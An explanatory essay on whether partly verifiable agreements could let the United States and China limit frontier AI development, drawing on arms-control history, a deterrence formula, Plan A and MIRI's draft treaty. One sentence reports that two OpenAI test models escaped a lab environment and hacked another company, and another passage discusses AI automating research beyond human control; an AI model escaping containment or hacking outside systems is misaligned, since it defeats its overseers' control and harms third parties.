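# Can partial verification plus intelligence support AI restraint agreements?

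## What verification means and what an AI restraint deal would limit

An AI restraint agreement would be a deal between states to limit some part of the development of advanced AI, such as the number of specialised chips a country runs or the size of the models it trains. No such deal exists. Proposals for one face an old objection from arms control, that the other side will sign and then cheat, so much of the debate is about how well the parties could check on each other. Some people think states could manage with checks that are known to miss some cheating. They point out that in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile forces with no inspectors on each other's soil. Others answer that AI is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a single successful violation might decide the competition. The two groups disagree partly about facts, such as what a satellite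 can see of a data centre or what a hidden project could achieve in a year, and partly about how much risk a government should accept in exchange for a limit on its rival.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "verification" to cover three different activities. Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification means judging, from that information, whether the party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement means responding when the other parties decide that it isn't, by protesting, imposing sanctions, or resuming the activity they had given up. Monitoring might produce a photograph of a large new building in the desert. Whether the building breaks the agreement depends on what the text forbids and on how officials weigh doubtful evidence, so two careful analysts can disagree about the same photograph. Even a correct judgment helps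 little if the government that makes it doesn't want to act.

Governments get their information in several ways. National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and signals collection, which it uses to check an agreement without entering the other party's territory. The standard example is an American satellite photographing Soviet missile silos. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors check the facility itself. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit uranium enrichment plants to weigh the cylinders and examine the seals. A declaration is a party's own statement of what it has and where, which others can check. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, had to declare their stockpiles, and inspectors then compared the lists with what was in the bunkers.

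Declarations are useful even though a cheat can lie in them, because an omission, if discovered, is evidence of cheating. If a country declares forty large data centres and a satellite finds a forty-first, nobody needs to work out what it is for, since leaving it off the list already broke the rules.

Partial verification is monitoring that the parties know will miss some violations but expect to catch the significant ones, meaning those large enough to change the balance between the parties. US officials in the 1970s based their standard of "adequate" verification on a similar idea. Covert projects and breakout are two frequently discussed ways of cheating on an AI agreement. A covert project is an AI effort that a party hides in violation of an agreement. Breakout is leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. It doesn't require secrecy, since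 a party could keep every rule for three years, then announce its withdrawal and put all its chips to work the same afternoon.

### How a frontier model is made

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires chips built for AI arithmetic. A developer installs tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a data centre, a warehouse-like building with a large power supply, a cooling plant and fast cabling that lets the chips work as one machine. In a training run, which can last for months, the chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answers.

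Training produces a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it, on far fewer chips than training took, to answer customers' questions, write software or do AI research. Engineers call this inference. Training and inference can use the same chips, which makes it harder to limit only one of them. A data centre that served customers in March can train a new model in April.

Compute is the general word for the processing power that goes into training or running a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Some rough arithmetic shows the scale. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that dates from 2022, can carry out at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Suppose that a real run gets 40 percent of that. Then 10,000 H100s working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform

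10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would reach that total in ten days, and 1,000 chips in a little under three years. So the FLOP total measures how big a run was, while the number of chips determines, for a given efficiency, how soon a party could do another.

Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), in which a chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two. The conversion is a bit crude because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, and because the ratio to the H100 depends on the number format used. It is usually good enough for comparing one country's stock with another's or with a cap.

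### What a deal could limit

The bluntest proposal is to cap hardware, either by limiting the number of H100e per country or per site or by banning new large data centres. Chips and buildings can be counted, at least in principle, but a hardware cap restricts every use of AI at once. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, raises this objection in its 2026 report on automated AI research. It says a recently proposed ban on AI data centres would slow AI research but also deny computing power to other problems. The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States imposes these export controls unilaterally, so they involve no Chinese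 commitment to verify.

A cap on training runs would limit the FLOP used to train any one model, but not the hardware a country can own. Countries could keep large data centres for ordinary business, which makes the cap easier to accept. But counting chips would not show whether a party complies. Verifiers would have to determine what the chips computed, and whether two runs of permitted size were really one run split in two.

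Much of the debate in 2026 concerns the automation of AI research, which is harder to measure. The worry is that AI systems will take over designing their successors and that progress will outrun anyone's ability to test or control the results. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of 2026, marked a sharp jump in hacking ability, and IFP asks readers to imagine jumps of that size every week or every day. Slowing this down is usually called "pacing", a term IFP finds vague, so it proposes a two-step definition. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, government would then give it incentives to move staff and compute to spreading existing AI through the economy or to research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does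 today.

IFP doesn't specify which activities the threshold should cover (perhaps those above a certain speed, or those aimed at particular capabilities), which is a serious gap for an agreement between rivals. Inspectors could at least try to count FLOP, but automated research has no agreed unit, and much of it consists of running models and writing code, which AI companies routinely do anyway.

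A halt is the strictest limit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A halt still needs a line between forbidden work and ordinary computing, since no state will switch off all its computers. Some of its advocates therefore want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the ability to monitor frontier development, evaluate it and, if necessary, enforce restrictions.

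The mildest kind of deal would require notification without capping anything. Each side would develop whatever it liked and promise to tell the other when something went badly wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the news on. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. A side would break its promise by keeping quiet about an incident, and the other could detect this only if it learned of the incident some other way.

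### The July letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month and later more than 1,300. The statement says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop what is "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.

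The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies issued approving statements, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Their request is modest. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear, they want the ability to brake, not a pause. They did not agree on the means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

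The statement contains no cap, threshold or verification scheme, so signing it is not evidence that the signer thinks partial verification would be enough. Anthropic later asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", wording that does not specify how verifiable the mechanism would have to be.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into trade grievances. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

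MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 affirmation as their model. Neither president made his policy conditional on the other's; each thought the restraint wise for his own country and said so. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new talks, which Trump and Xi agreed to at their Beijing summit in May 2026, to work the same way, as an exchange of testing methods and safety techniques with no bargaining over limits. This is a sound way to start, because if neither side gives anything up in return for the other's conduct, neither needs to verify it. But an approach without conditions is a poor fit for the problem in the July letter, where each party says it cannot slow down unless the others do.

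Before the September round, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to go further and define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow development. Signals from both capitals were unenthusiastic. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies, and suggested third-party audits of them.

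Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the new dialogue first met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. On 25 September, after the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

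Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump rejected "globalist" regulation of AI in his summit speech. Back in Washington, he changed his tone and announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. By early December, the press had not reported a formal session of the dialogue in Shenzhen or a working incident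 channel.

The Shenzhen talks produced one commitment that resembles a limit. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision without a human involved. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. China's foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific restriction on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides mean it, the commitment covers the use of AI in war and does not limit the development of frontier models.

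Other efforts are at an earlier stage or have a different purpose. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to get the G20 countries to agree to an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, though few people know what form it would take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report citing Politico. In the United States, six technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported. Those auditors will check American companies under an accord with their own government, so the arrangement does not involve one state checking another.

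The United States and China have no agreed limit on frontier AI development and no agreed measure for verifying one. The verification technology is also unfinished. IFP recommends that the US government and industry prototype it together, build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which would be NTM for data centres and would not need Beijing's permission.

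## The case that partial verification is enough

Defenders of partial verification claim that a government may be safer with a limit it can only partly check than with no limit. The argument has five premises.

1. No government can verify an arms agreement perfectly, so perfection can't be the condition for signing one.
2. A government needs to catch only significant violations, because smaller ones leave the balance between the parties roughly where it was.
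3. The risk of detection deters. A state may decide not to cheat even if it would probably get away with it.
4. Intelligence agencies watch the rival with or without a deal, so signing one doesn't cost a government any information.
5. The fair comparison is with an unrestrained race. Without the deal, the rival would be free to do openly what the deal forbids.

Hardly anyone disputes that perfect verification is out of reach, and governments argue instead about how much doubt to accept. In 1985 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in the preface to *Verification*, a book by the physicist Allan Krass, that "total certainty is unobtainable." Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections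 a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two sides signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

The premise about significance is harder to apply than it looks. In the SIPRI book, Krass describes a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production greater than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard would tolerate about 1 percent a year, or roughly 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium. Krass thought it hard to imagine such an increase upsetting the strategic balance, since each addition to a huge stockpile matters less than the one before. But the same material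 could make at least 1,000 weapons, and Harold Brown, President Carter's former defense secretary, observed that a president who called such verification adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of *The New York Times*.

Both reactions are understandable, but the calm one depends on the doctrine that two countries able to destroy each other several times over needn't worry much about a few more bombs. SIPRI says the idea of adequate verification developed in close connection with this view of small military changes. Applying the argument to AI requires a comparable reason to think that a small hidden effort wouldn't matter.

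History offers good support for relying on intelligence. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, points out that the United States and Russia would run their satellites, radars and listening systems even with no treaty to verify. Much of the information these systems collect is useful for both verification and general intelligence. For example, SIPRI explains that radio data from a missile test helps analysts work out how much the missile can lift, which the SALT II treaty limited, and how accurate it is, which the treaty didn't limit. But Woolf also warns that checking a treaty may take more specific information than general intelligence provides. So although a deal doesn't reduce what a government can see, the government may still see too little to judge compliance.

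Comparing an agreement with a race changes how one counts the harm from cheating. Suppose a country hides a training run that an agreement forbids. Without the agreement, it could have done the run openly, probably with more chips. The extra harm comes from what the honest party gave up, which could be a lot if it stopped its own frontier work and its rival didn't. The honest party may also have become less vigilant. According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, a government that wrongly believes a treaty has reduced a threat is unlikely to develop other tools against it. Premise 5 is right about the baseline, but it doesn't guarantee that a badly monitored deal is better than a race.

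### What "adequate" and "effective" demand

American officials made the idea of a significant violation part of an official standard. The Nixon administration spoke of "adequate" verification, and Brown gave the best-known explanation of the term in July 1979, when he defended SALT II before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said that no arms limitation agreement could ever be absolutely verifiable, and that the practical test was whether the United States could identify attempted evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to mount a sufficient response. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that officials graded the adequacy of verification by their confidence in it, from high to very low.

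Brown also argued that the Soviet Union was in a double bind because it could not cheat enough to matter without being noticed in time. This holds only if *d*, the smallest violation that monitors would reliably detect in time, is smaller than *s*, the smallest violation that would change the balance. If *s* is smaller, some violations would change the balance without being reliably detected in time. Better sensors lower *d*, but they do not change *s*, which depends on the weapon and on what the other side already has.

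The word "adequate" was a political liability. One senator told Brown that it bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be a little suspicious if her husband came home and announced he had been adequately faithful. Krass answers in the SIPRI book that the joke confuses a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. The treaty required the Soviet Union to comply fully, and "adequate" described how well the United States had to be able to check that compliance.

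The Reagan administration replaced the word with "effective". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new test as more stringent and interprets it as an emphasis on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, set out two principles. First, the administration would choose limits that mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them, rather than negotiate only over things that national technical means could detect. Second, besides detecting real threats in time, it would seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. Another formulation from the period called for "a positive assessment that the agreement is being carried out", which is much more demanding than finding no important violations.

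Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, gave the standard its usual definition in 1988, during the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. He said the United States wanted to be sure it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit.

Nitze's standard differs from Brown's less than the new word suggests. Both require only that significant violations be detected in time to respond. Nitze adds that the response should take away what the cheat gained. By 2024, "adequate" and "effective" meant more or less the same thing. In a paper on arms control in space, Michael Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation explains effective verification as verification "adequate" to detect, in time, noncompliance that might alter the strategic position of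 the United States. He adds that such a system needn't quickly discover every violation. In practice, the standard rose in the 1980s mainly through demands for more access and less ambiguity.

Nitze's clause about denying the benefit could matter much more for AI than it did for missiles. A government that finds forbidden missiles can build its own, or demand that the other side destroy them in front of witnesses. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley concludes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. By Nitze's definition, such verification would fail even if it caught every violation.

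### When cheating fails to pay

The claim that detection deters can be made exact with a little algebra. Consider a government deciding whether to cheat, and set the value of keeping the agreement at zero. Cheating that goes undetected gains *G*. Being caught costs *C*. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pC.

This is negative when p(G + C) is greater than G. So cheating fails to pay when

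p > G / (G + C).

To deter violations, monitors need to catch a larger share of attempts when the gain is larger relative to the penalty. If the gain equals the penalty (G = C), they need to catch more than 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the penalty (G = 9C), they need to catch more than 90 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times the penalty (G = 99C), more than 99 percent. Monitoring that catches 95 percent of violations therefore deters a state that could gain nine times the penalty, but not one that could gain ninety-nine times the penalty.

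Krass asked in 1985 whether deterring a secret nuclear test required a 90 percent chance of detection or only 30 percent, and concluded that the question had no objective answer. Under the formula, a 30 percent chance is enough only if the gain is less than about 43 percent of the penalty, while a 90 percent chance is enough for any gain up to nine times the penalty. An argument about whether outside monitoring is "good enough" for AI can't get far until the participants say how much they think a successful cheater would gain.

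Besides improving detection, the parties can satisfy the condition by raising the penalty for cheating or reducing the gain from it. If G = 9C, tripling the penalty lowers the required probability of detection from 90 to 75 percent. Part of the penalty is losing the agreement itself, which is worth more to some states than to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the view that China might accept a joint regime partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. A country in that position has more to lose if the deal collapses than one that expects to win the race.

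The model leaves out several things, and most of them make deterrence harder.

**False alarms.** The formula holds only if a compliant state is never blamed for cheating. Suppose monitors wrongly accuse it with probability *f* and it then suffers the full penalty. Complying now carries an expected loss of fC, and the condition becomes p > (G + fC) / (G + C). With G = C and a 10 percent rate of false alarms, monitors must catch 55 percent of real violations instead of 50. A state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. This makes it harder to fix partial verification with stricter monitoring, since Krass warns that monitors who pursue every minor breach inevitably raise more false alarms.

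Governments don't always act on the violations they find. According to Gleason, the United States raised concerns about Russian compliance with the INF Treaty in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014, declared a material breach in December 2018 and withdrew in August 2019. If a government punishes only a fraction *r* of the violations it detects, and the cheat keeps the gain from the rest, then deterrence requires *p* times *r* to exceed G/(G + C), where *p* is the chance of detection, G is the gain from cheating and C is the loss from being punished. With G = C and punishment in half the cases, even certain detection only brings the cheat to the break-even point. With G = 9C, *p* times *r* would have to exceed 0.9, but at the same rate of punishment it can't be higher than 0.5.

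Whether a leader cheats depends on his own estimate of *p*, the probability of detection, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose that G = 4C, so the threshold is 80 percent, and that the true chance of detection is 90 percent. A leader who thinks it is 60 percent will cheat and probably be caught, so the monitoring works but fails to deter him. Conversely, a leader who overestimates foreign intelligence may comply even though the true chance of detection is below the threshold. Intelligence agencies usually want to keep their monitoring capabilities secret, which makes *p* harder for leaders to estimate.

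The single number *p* also leaves out timing. The formula counts detection after one month and detection after two years equally as success, though a cheat caught after two years might keep most of the gain. Krass called the more elaborate game theory of his day "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because analysts had to simplify so much to get a solution. That seems fair for calculating the correct number of satellites. The simple condition is still useful for showing which disagreements about AI concern monitoring and which concern how much a cheat would gain.

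### A standard for AI

Daley comes closest to restating the adequacy standard for AI. He writes that "we need to make consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer", which contains both of Brown's conditions, significance and time. He has a fairly mild agreement in mind. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips and let monitors follow it. Each side would get warning of what the other was doing, but both could still carry out their declared runs, with no cap on capability.

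He chooses warning because it requires less of the parties, but he acknowledges that it would fail if a lead in frontier AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage. The leader would then have little reason to give its rival any warning (in the formula, *G* would be too large).

Daley doesn't rely on outside monitoring either. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. He worries that each extra measure of assurance also exposes secrets. A rival that learns how heavily a cluster is used may learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute. The inspected state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand still more access. This is a practical reason to accept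 some uncertainty, since a government that insists on near-certainty may get no agreement.

Most of the technical literature claims that strong verification is feasible if states cooperate, not that partial verification is enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods in three groups. A state can use one group, national technical means, on its own. The other two require access for inspectors or agreements about the hardware. Even if all three groups would work together, national technical means alone might not be enough.

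### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers in August, that a slowdown need not wait for years of research into tamper-proof monitoring devices. They call verification of limits on AI development "completely feasible with low-tech methods", by which they mean human inspectors with almost unlimited access. This is not an argument for partial verification, although it is easy to mistake for one.

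Choussat and Khoja call the scheme Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, with read-only access to corporate messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so the companies would mainly need to give the inspectors access. Inspectors could then look at the jobs using the most compute and check whether any were forbidden capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision.

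This would let inspectors check rules that satellites can't, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. Choussat and Khoja anticipate the objection about secrets by arguing that few are left to protect, because employees move between companies, firms post breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign states can bribe insiders or hack the network. If they are right, giving inspectors access would do less harm than Daley fears, and governments have less reason to settle for partial verification.

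To detect hidden projects, they suggest checking the chips that each country declares against chipmakers' production and sales records. Auditors could do this because few companies make advanced chips. Satellite images and electricity data would be "an additional precaution", so the methods of 1972 would supplement inspections and chip records. They cite as a precedent the Russian and American inspectors who later entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. If a country refused or withdrew access, they propose falling back on export controls, sabotage of suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These measures could slow a rival without an agreement, but they wouldn't help verify one.

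### The design of Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends the scenario's main course of action, called Plan A. It puts the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors.

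In the deal as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors in the factories and sales only to licensed customers. They then find the existing chips, using sales records and the visibility of large data centres. Finally, they move nearly all the chips, old and new, to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can inspect and monitoring devices record what the chips are doing. The devices would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

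Each country would still regulate its own companies. Development would continue under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check for unsafe work and competitors could catch up.

Kokotajlo also wants the arrangement to be reversible. Compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the two sides might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had at the start, and AI would improve even faster than in the race they had avoided. The plan is therefore to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. This directly lowers the payoff from breaking out in the deterrence condition, because a state that breaks out loses the hardware it would have used to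 profit from doing so. The other side must be able and willing to carry out the destruction.

The plan assumes at least as much access as Whole-Lab Inspection, with auditors in chip factories and data centres, devices on the hardware, and open research. Kokotajlo compares the relationship to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. This is much closer cooperation than two rivals monitoring each other by satellite.

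Yet Plan A does rely on partial verification where access falls short. The planners assume that each side will hide some chips (1.5 percent, on their estimate) and train the most dangerous system it can. They accept this because they expect a project on so few chips to fall behind the open ones. Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning impossible to cheat, but it is more accurate to say that cheating is possible and isn't expected to benefit the cheater. Nuclear inspection has a similar division of labour. Inspectors measure the material that states declare, and they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains.

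The hidden chips are tolerable under Plan A partly because the declared projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, a covert project of the same size would have years to catch up with the declared projects and then pass them. A stricter deal would need better verification because a violation that is insignificant under Plan A could be decisive under it.

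## The case for a stricter standard

Two groups that agree on little else think partial verification is too weak for AI. National security critics in Washington mainly distrust China, which they expect to cheat on any limit, and they want the United States to stay ahead. Advocates of a halt worry mainly about the technology itself. They think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, so they want a deal that no one could successfully cheat on.

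### The national security critics

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI treaties altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the Virginia think tank that published the paper in July as No. 665 of its Information Series. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

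They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and negotiators can cap. On a single day, one model could help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a new protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory each time. In their view states really compete over inputs such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity, and none of the things that matter suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

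The example is a good objection to an agreement that forbids particular uses of AI. It is a weaker objection to a limit on hardware or on the size of training runs, since verifying those limits doesn't require knowing what anyone asks the model to do. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which assumes that governments can keep track of at least some of the inputs. They could reply that denial is easier than a ceiling, because it requires controlling only what leaves the United States and its allies, while a ceiling requires knowing everything China has. But they also describe how badly the present controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling undermines their own policy, as it would a treaty.

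They also argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations did not. They say the same thing happened with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The asymmetry is plausible, and it probably extends to detection, since a secret project is more likely to leak in a country with a free press and employees who can easily change jobs. But Versailles is an odd precedent for stricter verification. By their own account, the other parties knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped.

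They also warn that cooperation can spread the technology it is meant to control. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, some of the nuclear technology and trained people that countries received for peaceful purposes ended up in weapons programmes. A bare cap on chips wouldn't carry this risk, but Plan A might, because it would have companies publish how they train their models.

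Finally, Dodge and Hochberg argue that slowing everyone down helps China because it is behind in models and hardware. This can happen even if nobody cheats, since a fixed ceiling makes the leader wait while China catches up, and inspections can't prevent that. Being behind might also give China a reason to comply, and Alexander reports the view that an enforced tie would suit it. But Dodge and Hochberg think China wouldn't settle for a tie and would try to speed up while the others slowed down.

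Chris McGuire takes a less absolute position in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He ran US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and during the first Trump administration he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control policy with Russia. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he advised Trump to hold narrow talks on safety but not to seek an agreement yet. He wrote that China would be unlikely to accept limits that kept it from catching up, and that any agreement it did accept would be "impossible to verify".

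He doesn't explain why verification would be impossible, but he says more about motive. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also haven't had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators produced nothing of substance before that crisis, but within nine months of it they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

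McGuire therefore recommends "maximum pressure". He puts China eight months behind and thinks much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. A China that far behind might welcome talks that put even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States, with its better models, would detect a violation and retaliate. Like the defenders of partial verification, he relies on deterrence, but he wants a higher chance of detection and a heavier penalty before anyone signs. He doesn't explain how superior models would detect a hidden project that he thinks nobody could verify today.

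The size of the lead also affects how long a secret project would need to catch up. If the United States stopped completely and China continued in secret at its present pace, China would reach the American level in eight months. If secrecy cut that pace to a quarter, it would need 32 months. With a two-year gap, it would need eight years at that slower pace. Under a deal like Plan A, where the declared projects keep advancing, a project that slow might never catch up. How much "a slowdown helps the laggard" therefore depends on how strict the limit is and how fast a hidden project could go.

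Other China specialists dispute McGuire's advice. On the eve of the summit, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want talks without bargaining over limits, object to his goal of eventually constraining both countries.

### The draft agreement for a halt

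The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The team thinks nobody can be allowed to build it even once, which is a higher bar than nuclear treaties have met. The Non-Proliferation Treaty usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. A superintelligence treaty with that record would have failed by MIRI's standard.

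The draft has three thresholds:

- Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP but within those limits would have to report it in advance, submit the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Training runs below the limit would need no permission. The limit is low by industry standards. Running 10,000 H100s for 100 days, as in the earlier example, would exceed it 35 times over, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

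Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The team estimates that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the declared sites, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

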